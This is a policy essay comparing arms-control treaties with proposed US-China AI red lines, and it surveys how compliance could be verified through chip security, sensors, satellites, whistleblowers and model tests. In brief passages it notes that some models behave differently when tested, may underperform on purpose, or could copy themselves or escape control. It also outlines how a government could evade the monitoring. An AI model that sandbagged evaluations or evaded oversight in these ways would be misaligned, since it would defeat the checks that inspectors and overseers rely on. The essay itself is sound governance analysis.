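The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, so the convention required almost nothing new of it. The Soviet Union would have had to make major changes to comply, but it signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme.

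In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth within a year but could not prove it. Russia did not admit to the weapons programme until 1992, after the Soviet government had cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention for about 20 years.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union broke the convention and faced no penalty. The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits soon stopped. In 2001 the US rejected a proposed inspection system for the convention, partly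 because it feared that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has legal uses. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that governments could use it, together with a Security Council resolution, to require companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. They would only have to clarify what the existing texts mean, although agreement even on that is unlikely at present. Diplomats could also use the convention as the basis for a red line against AI help with biological weapons, but that red line would have no inspectors either.

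### Nuclear weapons

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised never to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

Inspections were essential because the plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. American analysts wrote in 1963 that a plutonium weapons programme in its early stages was barely distinguishable from a peaceful one. Vaynman and Volpe explain that states could tolerate inspectors because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets. But they also thought inspectors could show Moscow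 that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that the world might have 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. It has nine today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. Several US allies also decided they didn't need their own bombs because they had American military protection.

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, after which the International Atomic Energy Agency sought wider access, including to sites that governments had not declared. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. Despite heavy pressure, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iran faced years of sanctions, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear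 sites.

Violating this treaty has thus brought severe consequences only for countries weaker than those imposing them. The five recognised nuclear powers have not disarmed and have faced no comparable penalty. That makes the treaty a good precedent for Washington and Beijing jointly stopping a third country from crossing an AI red line, but a poor one for either of them stopping the other.

### American and Soviet missiles

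In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union launched its spacecraft and its missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both. Moscow refused, and the talks failed.

By the early 1970s, space rockets and military missiles looked different. Space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres, while the armed forces kept their missiles in hardened underground silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections and reached the SALT agreements with the Soviet Union. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this difference between the rockets mattered independently of improvements in spy satellites, though negotiators still needed the satellites to count the silos.

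Satellites also exposed a breach in 1983, when the United States spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that a 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow. The United States made the radar's removal a condition of further agreements, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which went further than any earlier one, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

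Over the same period, the United States and the Soviet Union failed three times to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems. This is probably the best evidence in Vaynman and Volpe's study, because the two governments and their general relationship were the same in both sets of talks, which makes the technology a likely reason for the different results.

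The missile treaties eventually ended. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002. In 2014 it accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the intermediate-range treaty, and in 2019 it left that treaty too. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement.

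China took no part in these treaties. Vaynman and Volpe observe that it seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States. It has, however, joined the biological and nuclear treaties, neither of which required it to give up its nuclear weapons.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated it in 1987, developed countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1995, and the rest of the world followed by 2010. *Lessons for COP30* reports a 98% reduction in ozone-depleting substances. This success is compatible with Hoffman and colleagues' finding on environmental treaties, since one large success may not be visible in an average.

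The Montreal Protocol gave countries strong reasons to join. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to sign risked losing suppliers and customers. From 1990 a fund also paid poorer countries to change their factories, and China joined the protocol the following year.

Downs and colleagues were unimpressed by the Montreal Protocol, citing research that found the main polluters were already willing to make the early cuts. That was a fair criticism in 1996, but it applies better to the original treaty, which asked developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, than to the worldwide phase-out that followed. Members may have started with an easy promise and made it stricter once substitutes became cheaper and the trade rules had brought in nearly every country.

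One breach came to light in 2018, when scientists at air-monitoring stations noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again within about two years without any country imposing sanctions, as Chayes and Chayes would have expected. But the government was dealing with small factories that broke Chinese law, which is much easier than giving up a programme of its own.

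The table compares the four cases.

| Treaty | Did the leading states want the limit? | Could others see a breach? | Could they tell civilian from military uses? | What followed a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Washington did; Moscow only claimed to | Rarely | No | No penalty |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Yes, for other countries | Often, but inspectors missed Iraq | Only with inspections | Sanctions and sometimes war, but only for weaker states |
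| US-Soviet missiles | Yes, for long periods | Usually, by satellite and later by inspection | Yes, from about 1970 | Protests, bargaining and eventually withdrawal |
| Ozone | Yes, once substitutes looked affordable | Yes, by measuring the air | They rarely had to, because the limits covered nearly all uses | Pressure and practical help |

### Limits that scientists started

The IDAIS scientists hope that limits drawn up by researchers can become binding on states. This has happened before, though rarely in the way researchers first proposed.

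In July 1974, a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on safety precautions, with stricter ones for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in June 1976. Scientists who broke them could lose their public funding.

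The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use the techniques discussed there. The Asilomar rules therefore worked on researchers who published their results and needed grants, but had no effect on the Soviet weapons programme.

The Pugwash conferences resemble IDAIS more closely. In July 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned that nuclear war could end the human race. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. At later meetings, American and Soviet scientists discussed how to detect nuclear tests. In August 1963, the American, Soviet and British governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and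 under water.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty took eight years to negotiate and covered only the tests that other countries could easily detect. It allowed underground tests because the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how many inspections to permit. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996, but it has never come into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. It is also hard to know how much scientists contributed to the 1963 treaty, because the public was already frightened of fallout and the American and Soviet governments had just lived through the Cuban missile crisis.

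Human germline editing means changing an embryo's genes in a way that later generations could inherit. Scientists called for a halt in March 2015. That December, Congress stopped the US drug regulator from considering applications to try it. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and in March 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. The two countries now have similar bans without any agreement between them. Neither had much to lose, since edited babies offer no obvious military or economic advantage.

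Scientists started the ozone limits too. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about CFCs in June 1974.

| Subject | Scientists' warning | Rule in a leading country | Worldwide or great-power rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | US funding guidelines after 23 months | None on laboratory experiments |
| Nuclear tests | July 1955 | Not applicable | Partial ban after 8 years |
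| CFCs | June 1974 | US ban on most aerosol sprays after 4 years | Montreal Protocol after 13 years |
| Germline editing | March 2015 | US restriction after 9 months, Chinese criminal law after 6 years | None |

The IDAIS scientists first asked for red lines three years ago, which is not an unusually long wait by these standards. But the ozone negotiators could take 13 years because the damage was slow and partly reversible, and negotiators on AI can't count on developers improving their models that slowly.

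In every case except nuclear tests, which only governments carried out, national rules either came before the international rule or existed without one. AI red lines might follow the example of germline editing, with Washington and Beijing passing similar laws separately. Each government would then control its own companies, which both have shown they can do. But these laws would not reassure either government about the other's military laboratories.

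### Which cases AI resembles

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies over 29 periods. They rated each on whether outsiders could tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and businesses used it. Agreements were easiest for technologies that had few uses and whose military uses were easy to identify, such as long-range rockets after 1970. They were hardest in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where military and civilian versions look alike and the technology is widely used. By their own coding, 23 of the 29 periods strongly support their theory that these two traits affect how hard it is to reach an agreement.

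The two researchers put AI in the dead zone, together with cyber weapons and modern drones, and expect efforts to control military AI to fail. Their prediction is worth taking seriously, but the evidence for it is thin. The dead zone contains only five periods, and one of them covers motor vehicles, which there is no record of any government trying to limit. The same two researchers rated both the technologies and the outcomes.

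Their theory fits some red lines better than others. A treaty needs to separate civilian from military uses only if it allows one and bans the other. The Beijing line on replication would prohibit any system that can copy itself without approval, whoever built it, much as the Montreal Protocol eventually banned CFCs in nearly all uses. The line on cyberattacks is harder to apply because banks want models that can find weaknesses in their software. Attackers could use the same models, just as a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one.

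However, breaches of a ban that covers both civilian and military uses can still be hard to detect. Anyone can detect CFCs by sampling the air, but a model's ability to replicate itself can stay hidden on a private server until someone tests for it. A limit on very large training runs would be easier to monitor, as a limit on missile silos is, because data centres are large enough to count from space.

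The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 show that warships were easy to identify but much harder to weigh. Vaynman and Volpe use these treaties as an example of limits that states could check without inspections, because a battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship. But Downs and colleagues report that the United States failed to notice most of Japan's violations of the 1922 treaty. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. Similarly, an inspector could count data centres correctly but misjudge the models inside them.

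Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting what states do with a dead-zone technology instead of what they possess, because other governments can observe an attack more easily than a hidden ability. For AI, this would favour bans on using a model in certain ways over the Beijing lines that ban building one. But they admit that nobody can respond until the damage has happened. Governments might accept that delay for a cyberattack on a bank, but not for a system that has escaped human control.

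A technology can become easier or harder to limit over time. Rockets became easier to limit as their military and civilian versions diverged. Satellites became harder to limit as more people found uses for them, and so far the same has happened with AI.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology executives' warnings already justify urgent legal work. Koh and Walton may be right that governments should act on these warnings, but history gives more support to Chatham House's view that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis.

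The partial test ban came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Montreal Protocol came two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention that requires countries to report such accidents quickly, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on what to report.

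A crisis can make leaders want an agreement, but it doesn't make breaches easier to detect. Even after the Cuban missile crisis, the missile freeze of 1964 failed because the two sides couldn't agree on how to verify it. The Chernobyl convention succeeded quickly in part because it didn't ban anything, so it is a closer precedent for the new US-China incident channel than for a red line.

Some crises produce no agreement. In summer 2001, the United States rejected proposed inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans that autumn, but in December the United States still tried to end the talks on inspections. The Sverdlovsk leak did not lead to new rules either, because the Soviet government hid its cause. A government could hide an AI accident in the same way, or blame it on a foreign attack.

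Waiting for a real crisis is also dangerous if the first one could be too large to recover from. Chatham House's argument is more useful as a reason to prepare, because diplomats who had already agreed on definitions and inspection methods could offer leaders a finished text in the few months when they were willing to sign one.

### How much a few cases can prove

The four questions used to compare the treaties have 16 possible combinations of yes-or-no answers, and four treaties can illustrate at most four of them. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of visible breaches from the effect of leaders wanting the limit, especially since leaders may want a limit more when they can check compliance. All four cases began during the Cold War, and three concerned weapons that governments built themselves, whereas private companies now lead AI development.

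Hostile powers can accept real limits on weapons they have already built, as Washington and Moscow did when they destroyed 2,692 missiles. But a signature alone does not ensure compliance. The Soviet Union secretly ran a biological weapons programme for two decades after signing a ban on such weapons.

These cases do not show how likely AI red lines are to hold, because in none of them could the banned technology itself help hide a breach. Some AI models already behave differently when they detect a test, whereas a missile does not react to a satellite overhead.

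## Whether violations could be detected

The United States and China could probably detect a very large secret training run if each let the other count its chips and visit its data centres. A small run would be much harder to find, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a model lacks a forbidden ability. Most of the technology for monitoring what chips are doing still needs years of work.

Engineers focus on computing power because it is hard to hide. A thief can carry a model out on a disk, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few factories, use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat.

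### How many chips a violation needs

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's on Colville's estimate. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about what an H100 manages at 40% of its top speed, does 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A developer that wanted to reach the limit in that time would need

10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips.

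At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, counting cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts (MW).

But developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. The table assumes that their algorithms improve threefold each year.

| Years after signing | Operations for the same result | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 15 MW |
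| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

A fixed threshold would therefore soon stop covering the models it was written for. After two years, a developer could match their capability with a ninth of the permitted computation, or use the whole allowance to build a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ operations when the agreement began. Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but inspectors would then have to find 5 MW sites instead of 45 MW ones, and many more organisations could afford to break the rule.

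The threefold rate is only an assumption, and a violator with few chips might not get the full benefit of the improvements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that several of the most important ones help large and small training runs by different amounts. A violator willing to train for longer could use fewer chips than the table shows, since 16,000 chips could finish the original run in 180 days.

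*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four treaty proposals that cap the computation used in training, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest cap would prohibit many more of the dangerous models, but when the agreement began, a violator would need only about 320 chips to exceed it.

### The four things inspectors must establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, give the most detailed account of how governments could check each other. Inspectors would have to confirm that:

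- developers really used their chips as they declared;
- the declared work followed the rules;
- known data centres did no large undeclared work;
- nobody had a large hidden data centre, or many small ones working together.

A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of these was hardest to check, so even excellent monitoring of declared data centres would help little if that government could hide a large one.

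Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate layers of verification, each of which could verify compliance on its own: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, all three would miss it one time in eight. Real layers would not be fully independent, because a well-planned deception might defeat several at once.

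They don't expect these measures to enforce a fixed limit forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest AI abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

### Security features in chips

The first layer relies on features that manufacturers build into AI chips. One feature, secure boot, makes a chip run only approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of each job, such as a certificate that particular code and data produced a particular model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing the data to each other. A Chinese inspector could in principle test an American model this way and learn only whether it had passed.

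Limited versions already exist. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced forms of Confidential Computing, and the UK's AISI piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

These features would give inspectors the clearest view of what chips are doing, but current versions probably would not withstand an attack by an intelligence agency. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had passed a demanding certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in this kind of technology, including both its own and that of its competitor AMD. Each government would also have to trust chips from the other's suppliers. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in hardware they have already sold, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120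 billion. The world now has about five times that many AI chips.

A more ambitious version would make chips stop working unless they regularly received a licence. This would make hidden chips useless, but it could also let a rival switch off a country's data centres. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger.

### Devices attached to chips

The second layer uses network taps. The thousands of chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, so a tap that recorded a random sample of that data could show whether the traffic matched the declared job. Both governments would have to inspect the tap's design and agree that it could not be used to spy on the data centre or sabotage it.

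Taps that capture all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary parts, some of which they package with the chips. Taps further from the chips would be easier to install but would capture less. An operator that encrypted its traffic would also have to share the key, which could weaken its security.

Researchers are making some progress on the problem of trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), presented at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, proposes a way to fingerprint all data entering and leaving a cluster of chips. The fingerprints would give inspectors raw evidence of how the operator used the chips. Inspectors would still have to work out whether that use was legal, and the method does not address undeclared chips.

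Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful about a related device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it inside a tamper-resistant case. They estimate engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That makes it one of the faster technical options, if someone funds the work.

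The third layer uses sensors that measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. If an operator did secret work alongside a declared job, its chips would use more power than the job needed, or the job would seem suspiciously slow. Sensors alone cannot show that the declared job was real, so inspectors would repeat random pieces of it on separate computers and compare the results. Developers might still prepare false records that pass this check, a problem researchers have not fully solved.

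Those computers would need unusual protection because the developer would have to load its secret model onto them. In one arrangement, the inspecting side would supply and guard the machines, while the developer's side would guard the building and control what information left it.

Sensors would also have a margin of error. If it were 5%, an operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, more than the example's violator would need after two years. More precise measurements might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

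### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

The other three layers depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 200 people who knew about a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With only 20 people, it falls to 18%. A government could reduce it further by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely.

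An agreement could make reporting easier by giving employees regular private meetings with inspectors. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, although large rewards might also attract false reports. Scher adds that offers of asylum could cover a whistleblower's family, which would matter a great deal to a Chinese engineer considering exposing a state project.

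Interviews could catch people who tell inconsistent stories, even if they don't intend to reveal anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Scientists have not established that polygraphs screen people reliably. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

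National intelligence is the only layer of verification that can work entirely without the other side's cooperation. American and Soviet arms control treaties from SALT onwards allowed each country to monitor the other with its own satellites and other equipment, and prohibited interference with that monitoring. Spies and intercepted messages might reveal an AI project that satellites could not detect. But an intelligence agency may be unable to show its evidence to other countries without exposing its sources, so those countries would have to decide whether to believe the agency without seeing the evidence.

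These human methods also make the technical ones harder to defeat. A government that wanted to weaken a monitoring chip would need engineers to design the flaw and other people to get it into production, and any of them might reveal it.

Automation may undermine this advantage. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people will know what a laboratory is building. Data centres would still need builders and maintenance staff, but those workers might not know which model was running.

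### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can already find most large data centres that nobody has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation concerned with extinction risks, put the practical lower limit for detection at about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100s. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

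Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones largely because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled machinery, which look odd on such a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A 100 kW site fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

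In the worked example, the violator's site would fall below 10 MW after about 16 months. Satellites might then fail to detect it even if the operator did not try to hide it.

Electricity records would be of limited help in identifying data centres, because cryptocurrency miners, chemical plants and paper mills also use power steadily day and night. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, according to a 2023 estimate that probably misses some Chinese sites. At least 10,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, so inspectors could not visit all the small ones often.

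Investigators could instead start with the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is about 30 times as many as the example requires, though secretly gathering even a tenth of them in one place would be difficult.

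New chips are easier to track than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. Monitoring should start as early as possible, because every year without it adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find.

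### What governments and companies are already doing

Congress is considering a version of this system to enforce US export controls. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared the act in early December 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but has not yet voted on this one.

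In March the chip industry's trade association described the act's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

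Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November it said that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of Epoch's worldwide total. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect some equipment after delivery, but has not announced any penalty for customers who refuse.

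EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that Fleet Intelligence uses data from servers and the delay in their communications to judge where chips are. The delay limits how far away a chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,000 kilometres each way, so the chip is not in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. However, someone who extracted the secret key that identifies a chip could send the answer from a different machine.

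The act would require chipmakers to tell the government when they suspect that chips have reached a forbidden user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The version a House committee passed in March allowed up to a year after enactment for the tracking requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the text mentions "periodic" audits instead of random ones, so a company that knew the schedule could move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible, and the Commerce Department could answer it by choosing unannounced inspections.

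This programme would give red-line negotiators tested tools for locating chips, but not for determining what the chips were doing. It would provide no information about data centres in the United States or chips that China makes for itself. Beijing would want the same information about chips in the United States before accepting such tracking as part of an agreement.

### What inspectors can do without new technology

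Inspectors could start work long before engineers finish the more advanced tools. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, if chips cannot yet report their location securely, inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. In one design, 128 chips would communicate quickly with each other but very slowly with everything outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which involves sending only small amounts of text, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. However, it would block harmless training as well as dangerous training.

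If doubts remained, inspectors could have an operator switch off some chips, and could then check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the most reliable last resort for a declared site, because the operator can cut the power from one place.

Some of this has precedents in other industries. Since 1978 the US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. But no country has used that right, so it provides little evidence of whether the US or China would admit inspectors to a secret site, where they might learn more than the host government wants to reveal.

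### Limits on abilities and limits on computing power

Most verification methods check how developers use large numbers of chips, but the Beijing red lines mostly concern what AI systems can do. Even perfect chip monitoring would therefore leave much of the list unchecked.

Heavy use of computing power is a useful warning sign that someone is building a new frontier model, which still requires a lot of it. But a system that copied itself might run the copy on a single server, and a criminal could attack a hospital with an existing model, without training a new one. Baker and colleagues study only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and acknowledge that smaller uses could also be dangerous.

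Research on self-improvement is particularly easy to hide in its early stages. Scher reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers need more chips to learn whether an idea works at full scale, which would give inspectors a better chance of detecting the work.

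Scher lists 28 ways to monitor such research, including resident auditors and AI tools that would read all of a company's code and report only violations. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, so he will consider more intrusive methods than most governments would accept. He acknowledges that some of the 28 are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

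Violations of the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would also be hard to detect. A small AI system may be enough for a narrow military task, so monitoring large data centres would not show whether an officer had approved a target.

### Testing another country's models

Tests would address the red lines more directly. Inspectors could put a model in a closed network to see whether it tried to copy itself, or ask it to help design a nerve agent. If it succeeded at either, they would have strong evidence of a violation, even if its developer had used little computing power.

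Inspectors would first need to know that they were testing the right model, because a developer could hand over a weaker version and keep the dangerous one. Monitoring the developer's chips would help, because it could show which models the developer had trained and whether it was running the one that inspectors had tested. Tests and chip monitoring therefore work better together than either does alone.

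Governments have good reasons to resist such tests. A foreign inspector might steal the model or learn how well it could break into defended networks. The test questions can also reveal the inspecting country's secrets, since a good test of whether a model can help make biological weapons shows what that country knows about making them.

Confidential Computing could reduce these risks by releasing only a "pass" or "fail" result. But someone must still decide who sees the test questions. A developer that can read them in advance can train its model to pass without removing the dangerous ability, while one that can't must trust that the test won't extract other information. The program that runs the test could prevent inspectors from copying the model, but this would depend on the same imperfect chip security as the first layer.

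Passing a test would also be weaker evidence than failing one, because a model might underperform on purpose, and later training or better tools can give it abilities it lacked when tested. Inspectors would have to repeat the tests as developers changed the model, which would give inspectors more chances to see what its owner wanted to keep secret.

### Which methods are ready

The table separates methods that governments could use now from those that need more work. Methods that need consent require the inspected government to let in foreign inspectors or equipment.

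| Method | Readiness | Does it need the other side's consent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Usable now | No | Often misses small or carefully hidden projects |
| Tracing chip sales | Usable now | Not for a country's own exports | Leaves around a million chips unaccounted for |
| Location checks by signal delay | In use on over 100,000 chips | Yes, inside the other country | Someone may steal a chip's key |
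| Counting chips and installing cameras | Usable now | Yes | Covers only known sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Mostly, because staff need safe access to inspectors | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Slowing connections between chips | Needs small changes to existing equipment | Yes | Blocks harmless training too |
| Secure monitors beside chips | Under two years for one version | Yes | Not proven against a determined government |
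| Full network taps, sensors and repeated work | Probably needs years of development | Yes | Developers may be able to fake the evidence |
| Strong security inside chips | Limited versions exist, but better ones may require new chips | Yes | Past designs have had many flaws |
| Confidential tests of models | Small pilots | Yes | A pass does not prove that an ability is absent |

Methods that work without consent are best at finding large buildings and large purchases. Almost every method that would show what happens inside a data centre requires consent. Washington could therefore learn more about China's chips on its own, but it could not verify a red line on what China's models can do unless Beijing cooperated. Beijing has the same problem with American laboratories.

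A government determined to cheat could keep some chips off the register when the agreement began, divide the work among small sites or describe forbidden training as something legal. Dividing the work slows it down, though, and an unusual hiding place may require outside help. A government building a data centre underwater, for example, might have to hire one of the few companies with the experience to do it, and someone there could report the project.

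### What feasibility studies cannot show

None of these studies can show how likely inspectors would be to catch a real violation. Nobody knows, for example, whether today's methods would give the 32% chance of timely discovery that Gan's example required.

After interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. This is encouraging, but a violator would look for difficulties they had not identified. They also warn that determined governments could probably get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make much more progress. Their paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

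The 10 MW limit for satellites comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. The analysis tested the program on data centres that researchers already knew about, so the program's perfect score above 10 MW does not show whether it could find one that a government had disguised.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and they don't examine how the US and Chinese governments would each check that the other was policing its companies properly. These problems could stop an agreement even if all the equipment worked.

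A joint exercise would give better evidence than another paper study. One government could hide a small cluster of chips containing nothing valuable, and the other could try to find it using methods both had agreed on in advance. Both would learn roughly how often the checks failed, but each would also learn something about how the other hides things, and both might refuse for that reason alone.

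## What could make a violation costly

The harshest responses to a rival breaking an AI agreement would also hurt or endanger the government that chose them. The most believable threat is to resume whatever both sides had stopped, because a government that discovers cheating would usually want to do that anyway. That threat could help enforce limits on the pace of AI development, but it would do little about an AI system that had escaped human control, since building a second dangerous system wouldn't undo the harm from the first.

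The earlier condition for deterrence compared the gain from a violation, *G*, with the chance of detection, *p*, and the penalty, *L*. It assumed that the penalty always follows detection. Let *w* be the probability that the other government really imposes it. The threat then works when

*p* × *w* × *L* > *G*.

If *p* and *w* are both one half, the penalty must be more than four times the gain. If *p* stays at one half but *w* falls to one tenth, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain. A modest penalty that a government would certainly impose can therefore deter more than a severe one that it probably would not.

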